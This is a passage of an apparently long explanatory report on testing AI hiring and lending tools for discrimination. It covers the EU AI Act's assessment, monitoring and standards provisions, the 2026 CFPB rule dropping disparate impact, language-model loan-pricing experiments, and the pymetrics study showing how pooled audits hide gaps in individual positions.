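Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to screen job applicants must therefore carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same screener does not have to.

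The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect "in the specific context", what harm they might suffer, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer sends the results to the authorities and must update the assessment if any of these elements changes. The assessment could therefore cover a use the vendor did not anticipate.

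However, the assessment is a written analysis, and Article 27 does not require any testing. The council could list discrimination against older applicants as a risk without checking whether the screener rejects more of them. In similar cases, it may also reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one from the vendor, so risks the vendor missed could also be missed in the new setting.

### Monitoring by the provider

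Article 72 offers the best chance of finding bias in conditions that nobody foresaw. The vendor must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 9, the vendor must use the results to reassess the system's risks. If employers began to use the screener for a new type of job and a gap appeared there, this monitoring could detect it.

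A vendor's monitoring could detect context-dependent discrimination only if the vendor received the right data. Under the Act, deployers "may" provide data, but they are not required to hand over applicants' results by group. A vendor that receives complaints and technical error reports but no selection rates could monitor its product conscientiously for years without learning that the product rejects Black applicants at a higher rate for one kind of job.

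The Omnibus also removed the Commission's chance to require results by job or by group in a binding template for monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt that template, with a list of the elements plans must contain, by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance by 2 September 2027, with an optional template, so it can only recommend such results. The European Union argued that providers need flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisations, which is reasonable for a law that covers everything from exam software to border control.

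### Who checks the work

Providers of recruitment and credit systems assess their own compliance. Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, a provider may need an independent assessor. Once satisfied that its system complies, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

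The Act therefore lacks the independent auditor that New York requires, and it doesn't require a public summary of bias results. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough assessors are available.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can inspect the vendor's work afterwards. They can demand its documentation and its training and test data, and can obtain remote access where appropriate. For banks, the financial supervisor normally has this role. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model.

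National equality bodies can get documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the system has discriminated, Article 77 lets an equality body ask the authority to organise technical testing. The investigators could choose any jobs, prompts and identity signals for the test, including ones the vendor never considered, but somebody would have to suspect a problem first.

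The penalties are far larger than New York's. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum for most breaches by companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the enforcement system is incomplete. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum listed only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their main contact point, and three more that had done so provisionally.

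### What the European standards add

Companies will look to technical standards for the detail that the Act lacks. An AI system that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised by listing it in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing these standards.

The most relevant standard is a draft on managing bias, prEN 18283. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, Germany's standards institute, the draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or from the design of the algorithm. DIN scheduled the English draft for November 2026. The catalogue's summary does not mention tests by job or by prompt.

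The draft covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". A vendor whose specification mentioned only equal results overall might argue that a gap in a single job was not "unwanted" bias. That argument would be weak if the gap was likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, because Article 10 covers such biases whatever the specification contains.

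A draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that the committee sent it out for consultation in May 2026. It will not supply a threshold either, since DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the document does not specify acceptable levels. The formal vote on a third standard, which covers quality management, ended in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

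Two older CEN-CENELEC documents offer technical guidance. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) describes ways to measure bias, and *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to reduce it. The second is better suited to a screener that gives yes-or-no answers than to a chatbot that writes summaries of candidates. Neither is a harmonised standard, so following them does not give a provider the presumption of compliance. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the standards bodies' role under the Act, questions whether those bodies are suited to the task, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

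Rushing the standards could weaken their first editions. In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. They would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they use this route for the bias standard, a proposal made in the consultation to require separate tests for different jobs or prompts would come too late for the first edition.

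### The delay to the high-risk rules

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems by 16 months from their original start date of 2 August 2026. Some large European companies had publicly asked for a pause in 2025, and lawmakers argued that late standards and late appointments of national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. That argument has some merit for bias testing, because a vendor choosing its own metrics without guidance might have spent money on tests that an authority later rejected, and few authorities were ready to examine the results.

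Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package as a retreat from protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination laws still protect people who apply for jobs or loans during the delay, but these applicants will find it harder to prove a case if nobody has to test the AI tool used to assess them or keep its records.

The delay may also leave some systems exempt after it ends. Under Article 111, the Act's duties generally do not apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market when the rules took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the later date gives vendors 16 more months to qualify. The European Union also clarified that once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a particular type and model, it may keep selling others with the same design.

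A screener that went on sale in November 2027 could thus avoid the bias duties indefinitely. In practice, vendors often update language-model tools, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. An employer's new prompt probably would not count as one, although it might change the results for some groups just as much. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

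### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An outcome audit requires data on which group each person belongs to, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so companies can test for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the permission already applies, well before the high-risk duties do. An employer can therefore examine its own applicants' results by ethnicity, for each job and under the prompts it actually uses, while a vendor often cannot see that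 information.

Lawmakers reasoned that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that detecting it serves a substantial public interest. The objection is that more companies will hold sensitive data, which could leak or be used to discriminate. Article 4a therefore sets strict conditions. A company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

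Some of these conditions make context-dependent discrimination harder to find. A paired test uses invented applicants, so a company may have to explain why such a test is not enough before it examines real people's ethnicity. The company could point to jobs or identity signals that its paired tests do not cover. It also may not share the sensitive data with other parties. This seems to prevent employers from pooling applicants' records with a vendor to get a large enough sample for each job, and it could complicate an outside auditor's work.

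The amendment gives this permission without requiring anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10 from December 2027, but an employer may choose not to check.

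## How are lenders tested for discrimination, and what changed in 2026?

US fair lending law makes lenders liable for discrimination and lets regulators inspect them. It doesn't require a published yearly audit, as New York City does, or testing before sale, as the EU AI Act does. Lenders test their own models mainly to prepare for an inspection or a lawsuit, and the results usually stay confidential.

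Two statutes ban discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages as well as the sale and rental of homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers credit of every kind, including car loans, credit cards and business loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules under ECOA, which are called Regulation B. In April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

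### How supervision works inside lenders

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of lenders' own testing. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, held before the rule changed. Financial regulators can examine a lender without suspecting anything, tell it to fix weaknesses, and begin enforcement if it does not. In employment, by contrast, the EEOC mostly waits for complaints. The interviewees said these examinations of lenders drove their work far more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer at one institution said the institution would not review its models at all without the legal risk.

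Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. The team rates each model by how directly it affects customers, then reviews its variables. Some lenders keep a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of variables that need more analysis, and a green list of variables with a clear link to creditworthiness. This review can catch an obvious stand-in for race, such as a postcode. It is less suited to a language model that reads free text, because an applicant's dialect is not a listed variable.

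Lenders usually also run a disparate impact test on models that approve or price loans. They compare approval rates using impact ratios or simple differences, and average scores using the standardised mean difference (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation). Regulators have never prescribed a metric or a threshold, so practice varies widely. One bank compared predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical gap. Another often skipped the statistical test when a model used only ordinary credit data.

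The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' conduct generously. Even so, it shows that supervision can produce regular testing without a prescribed formula. That testing is selective, however. An engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although ECOA also protects traits such as age and religion.

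### Regressions on real decisions

A raw gap in approval rates may reflect differences in applicants' finances. Examiners and lenders therefore use regression, a statistical method that compares applicants while holding other recorded factors constant. A common version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta B+\gamma_1x_1+\gamma_2x_2+\cdots$$

Here $p$ is the probability of approval, $B$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, and the $x$ terms are factors such as credit score and income. If $\beta$ is clearly below zero, Black applicants were less likely to be approved than White applicants with the same recorded finances. Controls can greatly change the result. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2024) reports that Popick's 2022 study of real mortgages found a racial gap in interest rates of 13.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which fell to about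 6.5 after controls.

The single $\beta$ is an average, so it can hide a problem at one branch or in one type of loan. Suppose 2,000 Black and 8,000 White applicants have identical finances. A lender approves 75% of both groups, except at one branch with 200 Black and 800 White applicants, where it approves only 60% of the Black applicants. The overall approval rates are 73.5% for Black applicants and 75% for White applicants, and *z* is about −1.4, a difference that chance could easily explain. At the branch alone, *z* is about −4.2. An analyst could find the gap by letting $\beta$ differ between branches, but would need a reason to divide the data that way and enough applicants at each branch.

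Regression works best on decisions that involve human discretion. If a model decides only from the factors in the equation, controlling for all of them should leave a $\beta$ of about zero, even if one factor is a strong stand-in for race, so lenders also look at plain impact ratios.

Outsiders can run some of these checks on mortgages, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to publish data on individual loans. But the public files omit credit scores, which makes borderline applicants hard to identify. No comparable public record exists for car loans or credit cards.

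### Estimating race from a name and address

Mortgage applicants may state their race, but lenders usually lack this information for other loans. They estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

The formula gives the probability that a person with surname $s$ living in area $g$ belongs to race $r$. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White. Suppose also that the applicant's area contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4)/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80%.

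Black and colleagues report that a CFPB paper on the method gave lenders the confidence to use it. But the method's errors tend to make real gaps look smaller. If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White ones, the true gap is 20 points. If a quarter of the people classed as Black are really White, and 5% of those classed as White are Black, the measured approval rates are 65% and 79%, a gap of 14 points.

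The errors are also uneven. The method often classes a Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly White area as White, so it is weakest at finding discrimination that affects Black borrowers mainly in White neighbourhoods.

### Comparing similar files

Examiners also compare individual applications. Under the procedures that federal bank regulators issued in 2009, examiners concentrate on marginal applicants, those who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. An examiner might take a rejected Black applicant with a credit score of 655 and look for approved White applicants with similar or weaker finances. The examiner also checks whether staff helped some applicants more than others, for instance by suggesting that an applicant pay off a credit card before the lender decided.

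Of the methods lenders and examiners use, this one comes closest to testing Dovidio and Gaertner's idea that discrimination concentrates in unclear cases. It can reveal unequal help or a selectively applied exception that a regression would miss because nobody recorded it as a number. But reading files is slow, so examiners choose a few products, branches or periods and can miss problems elsewhere. A small set of files may also contain no close matches.

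### Testers who pose as borrowers

Paired tests of lenders traditionally use people, who visit or phone a lender with similar invented finances and record what the staff tell them. The CFPB sent testers to branches of BancorpSouth, a regional bank, and used the results in a discrimination case it brought with the Justice Department in 2016.

Testers can discover that staff discourage some customers from applying, which no analysis of applications would reveal. Testers normally stop before submitting an application, because lying on one is a crime, so they learn little about final decisions. A few visits also can't cover every branch, employee and script.

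Researchers with access to a model can run a paired test through to the loan decision. Cook and Kazinnik did this with five language models that a bank could run on its own computers. In the simple version, they told the model in a prompt that it was a loan officer and that a Black or White man with a given credit score wanted a loan. The detailed version described a mortgage application and added the applicant's income, the loan amount, his debts relative to his income, and the loan relative to the home's value.

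The researchers generated 197 applicants to resemble real mortgage applicants from 2019. They asked each model what interest rate to offer each applicant, describing the applicant once as a Black man and once as a White man. They set the models to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so any difference within a pair came from race. Another version of the prompt replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black.

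The table shows the average difference in basis points. A positive number means the model charged the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, more.

| Model | Race stated, simple | Race stated, detailed | University only, simple | University only, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
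| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

More information generally narrowed the gap. When the prompt stated race, the average gap shrank in three of the five models, and the share of pairs with different rates fell in four, including Mistral, where it dropped from 51% to 23%. A model given only a credit score may use race to infer the applicant's other finances, and the detailed prompt leaves less to infer. The researchers say the narrowing fits this explanation, but they also suspect prejudice because gaps remain.

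But with the detailed prompt, the average gap more than doubled in the larger Llama model and rose from 10 to 16 basis points in Command R+. Command R switched from favouring Black applicants to charging them more. Four of the five models had a larger gap than the 6.5 basis points Popick found in real mortgages after controls.

Added context therefore does not always increase bias, although it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. The kind of context may explain the difference. Their tests added details about the employer and its standards, while the mortgage prompt added facts about the applicant.

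The result also depended on whether Mistral was asked about pricing or approval. With the simple prompt, it generally charged Black applicants with low credit scores more than White ones, but was more confident about approving them. Both differences shrank above a score of about 650. An auditor who checked only approvals would have found a bias in favour of Black applicants and missed the higher prices.

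An even smaller change to the prompt reversed the gap. When the simple prompt described the loan officer as white, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants. When it described the officer as Black, Mistral charged Black applicants 37 basis points less, and with a Latino officer the difference was 1 basis point. These three results average less than 2 basis points in favour of Black applicants, so a pooled test would have shown almost no bias. With the detailed prompt, the gap was between 7 and 14 basis points for all three officers.

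These models date from July 2024, and Cook and Kazinnik accept that banks do not normally let a language model decide loans by itself. The university test is also harder to interpret than the test that stated race, because nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the models could have reacted to religion. The experiment is stronger evidence that a verdict can depend on the prompt than it is of how much bias there is in lending today.

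### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a disparate impact test finds a gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a method called drop-one analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the gap, and repeats for each variable. Several interviewees thought the method no longer worked for complex models, in which many variables together can stand in for race. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best.

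How much accuracy to give up is a business decision, and some lenders will give up none. One specialist described modellers who rejected an alternative because it scored 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the original, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The specialist pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. Some teams search for alternatives mainly to have something to show the examiner.

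Fear of disparate treatment claims also limits the search. Many lenders do not let model developers see data on race, or even the results of the bias test. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One lender gives developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, so that they cannot work out applicants' race through repeated trials.

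Cook and Kazinnik found a pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponded to race and adjusted it while the model was answering, a correction that many of these lenders might consider too risky. The adjustment reduced the gap by about a third on average. In the larger Llama model, with the detailed prompt and race stated, the average gap fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points.

A search that considers only the overall gap can also make context-dependent discrimination worse. Suppose a model has an impact ratio of 0.85 for both new and existing customers, and the two sets of customers are equal in size and have equal White approval rates. An alternative with a ratio of 0.98 for one set and 0.78 for the other would raise the overall ratio to 0.88 but widen the gap for the second set. Considering several traits makes the search harder, because a change that narrows the gap for one group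 may widen it for another.

### What the CFPB changed in 2026

Regulation B had recognised the effects test, credit law's version of disparate impact, since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B to state that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The rule took effect on 21 July.

The CFPB bases its argument on the statute's wording. According to *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), an article on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the agency says that ECOA never mentions disparate impact and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The article adds that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on the law's legislative history instead.

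Opponents reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact in employment. They add that Congress removed draft language that pointed to intentional discrimination only, and later twice refused to narrow the law that way. Lower courts have accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the law allows them. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts to side with the opponents again and the Supreme Court to be more sceptical.

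Disparate treatment and the deliberate use of proxies remain illegal. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, quotes the new wording, which covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. The rule would still prohibit a lender from excluding certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but it apparently would not cover a model that learned by itself to penalise a pattern common among Black borrowers, if nobody intended it.

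After the change, comparing similar files and using paired testers can still provide evidence of disparate treatment, but impact ratios and searches for less discriminatory models lose much of their federal legal purpose outside housing. Regression had already lost some of its legal usefulness. Black and colleagues note that, before the rule, the CFPB had said it would not pursue bias cases based on statistics alone. That is a particular problem for context-dependent discrimination, because a statistical pattern may be the only evidence it leaves.

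The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, so a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement. It barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Supporters say lenders can now use advanced models with less legal uncertainty. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) takes this view, but also reports critics' warning that regulators will find it harder to detect unintended bias in automated decisions. The CFPB accepted that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB expected lower compliance costs but said it lacked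 the data to estimate them.

The interviews support the critics on one point, because if examinations are the main reason lenders test their models, fewer examinations will probably mean less testing. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reported in August 2026.

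### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued over the rule in Washington, DC, in May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test models for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so the rule will probably remain in force at least until then. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October.

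Disparate impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by a home. The Supreme Court upheld these claims in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015, and the CFPB cannot change the Act through Regulation B. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the court's decision. If a bank's models produced the same unjustified racial gap in mortgages and car loans, mortgage borrowers could bring a federal disparate impact claim, but car loan borrowers would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

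State law fills part of this gap. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). National lenders therefore still have reason to test, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a lawyers' guide to the change, advises lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis.

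Those state laws face challenges too. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says that under the rule, a challenger could rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show a large or statistically significant gap. It also objects that mortgage lenders would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids.

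## Can a tool pass on average and still discriminate in particular jobs?

Suppose an employer uses one tool to screen applicants for warehouse and finance jobs, and 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each type of job.

| Job | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 60% | 0.75 (White) |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 (Black) |
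| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

An auditor who pooled the two jobs would report equal results because two large gaps cancel out. In the earlier lending example, the totals hid one branch's gap because the branch was small. For finance jobs alone, *z* is about −2.9, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the warehouse results don't help a Black applicant rejected for a finance job.

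Pooling can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the tool instead passes 70% of all warehouse applicants and 40% of all finance applicants, whatever their race. If 80% of White applicants apply for warehouse jobs and 80% of Black applicants apply for finance jobs, the pooled pass rates are 64% and 46%, a ratio of 0.72. The tool would fall below the four-fifths threshold even though it passes both groups at the same rate in each job.

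### How the pymetrics tool worked

Bommasani and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often pooling hides gaps in practice. Their pymetrics data cover recommendations made from December 2018 to December 2022 on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The tool assessed applicants by their results in 12 or 16 short online games, not by their résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to consider anyone the model had not recommended.

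The vendor therefore supplied hundreds of models, each built around a different set of employees, and there was no reason to expect the same racial gap in all of them. It also tried to remove bias from each model, so any racial gaps in the data appeared despite that effort.

### Results for each position

The pooled results look acceptable. The tool recommended 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 53.3% of Asian applicants, and the lowest impact ratio for any group was 0.90, for Black applicants.

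The researchers then checked each position separately for adverse impact, the US guidelines' term for a gap that calls for scrutiny. They recorded it when a group's ratio was below 0.8 and its gap with the most-selected group was statistically significant. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 positions for the Black comparison and 883 for the Asian one, around half of the total.

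Running hundreds of tests creates a problem of its own. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty finds a significant gap where none exists, so 772 tests of a perfectly fair tool could produce about 39 false alarms. To limit these, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The analyst ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with

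$$\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The analyst finds the last p-value on the list that is no higher than its limit, then accepts that result and every one ranked before it. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

After the correction, the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 136 to 82 (10.62% of those tested). For Asian applicants, it fell from 75 to 47 (5.32%).

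Chance could still account for some of the adverse impact, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and one of several groups will often do best by chance. The results for Hispanic applicants suggest that chance explains little of it. Nearly as many Hispanic people applied as Black people, so chance should have affected the two groups about equally, but only six of 748 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

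The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the tool had recommended all applicants for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

Sorting positions by occupation reveals part of the pattern. The table gives selected results for Black applicants, after the correction.

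| Occupation | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |
| All positions | 0.84 | 772 | 10.6% |

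The overall figure is 0.84 rather than the pooled 0.90 because it averages the ratios for individual positions, and White applicants were not the most-selected group in every position. Only architecture and engineering has an average below four-fifths, so an auditor who reported one ratio per occupation would miss most of the affected positions. Management's average of 0.87 is above four-fifths, but about one in seven management positions showed adverse impact.

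Analyzing race and sex together also changes the results. Black women submitted 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while women as a whole submitted 0.56% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against women.

The published figures suggest that pooling results across positions mostly diluted large gaps in some positions with small gaps in many others. Sarah Bana, one of the paper's lead authors, described a different pattern when Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed the researchers about why their results differed from earlier ones. She described a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and said this was "roughly the pattern we found". If large gaps in opposite directions had cancelled out, many positions should have shown adverse impact against White applicants, but only four of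 877 did.

### The same person in several positions

The researchers also looked at people who applied more than once, about 16% of the total. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. Neither a pooled ratio nor a position-level ratio would reveal this, because both count applications without linking those made by the same person.

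The researchers found no such excess in the Kline, Rose and Walters experiment, where a mix of people and algorithms at many companies made the decisions. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from many employers relying on one vendor. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, so repeated rejections should have been close to random. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate might be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different tool.

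In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics applied 495 of its models to 939 past applicants. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models, so whether a person was recommended depended heavily on which position they applied for.

### New York's guidance and the US guidelines

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling all of a vendor's results is "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete," way to apply the US guidelines. The 1978 guidelines were meant to identify discrimination by a single employer and are applied to one job at a time. A vendor's pooled results combine decisions that different employers made separately.

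New York's official example, by contrast, uses data that a vendor collected from multiple employers, and appears to pool it all before calculating the ratios. The researchers say that their recommendation to measure each position separately may therefore contradict the city's guidance. The conflict is milder than that suggests, because New York's auditors are allowed to add calculations to the required ones. An auditor could publish a ratio for each position alongside the pooled ratio, but the law gives a vendor no reason to pay for the additional calculations.

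In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The federal Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in November but that no final rule had yet appeared. Rescinding the rules would weaken the researchers' legal argument against pooling, but not their statistical argument.

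### The vendor's side

The company's own researchers had earlier studied about 400,000 candidates and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues do not dispute this finding, and their own pooled figures match it. The company's researchers also made the fair point that many traditional hiring tests produce much larger racial gaps, so an employer that dropped these games might replace them with something worse.

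The earlier study also contains a hint of the later finding. For the 52 models with enough Black candidates, it reported an average Black–White ratio of 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8. Some of those low ratios would be noise, and the two studies used different comparison groups, but an average of 0.93 was still compatible with a substantial number of poor results.

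*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the new study. pymetrics' more recent New York audit looks better than the older data. *Understanding Your Assessment*, which pymetrics published with the July 2025 audit, covers candidates from 2024. Among the groups large enough to compare, Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and Asian applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 0.91. The company may have improved its models, or the mix of employers and applicants may have changed.

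The summary gives no results by position or employer, so readers cannot tell whether the gaps in individual positions have gone. It also leaves out 317,513 applicants of unknown race, about two-thirds of the total, and covers only the default cut-off, which employers can change. The company tells employers that the results show its assessments are fair, but the auditor, BABL AI, states that it did not certify the model as free of bias.

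### What the study cannot establish

Most applicants in the 2018–2022 data had not stated their race. The researchers therefore expect that they underestimated the harm, because these applicants include more people who applied to affected positions, and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They probably did undercount the people affected. The effect on the ratio in any one position is less certain, because the ratio could move either way if the people who stated their race did better or worse than the rest of their group.

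Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule provides a consistent measure for all these positions, but US employment law would not cover many of them.

The data also predate the widespread use of language models in hiring. The pymetrics models used only game results and always gave the same score for the same play, so their scores could not vary with names, dialects or prompts, as a language model's can. Pooling can hide gaps in either kind of tool, but the 10.62% figure cannot be used to estimate how often a résumé screener would produce them.

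The study does not identify the cause of the gaps either. Bana told Smith that the games may pick up behaviour that stands in for race, and that the models learn from workforces that probably were not very diverse, but called the first explanation a guess. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's own summary for general readers, overstates the finding by saying the tools "increase racial bias", because the researchers did not observe what the same employers would have done without the tool.

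They also did not measure whether the recommended applicants were better at the job, so they could not tell whether the employers had a legal defence. The 82 positions deserve investigation for possible discrimination against Black applicants, but the finding does not prove a violation in any of them.

### Small numbers

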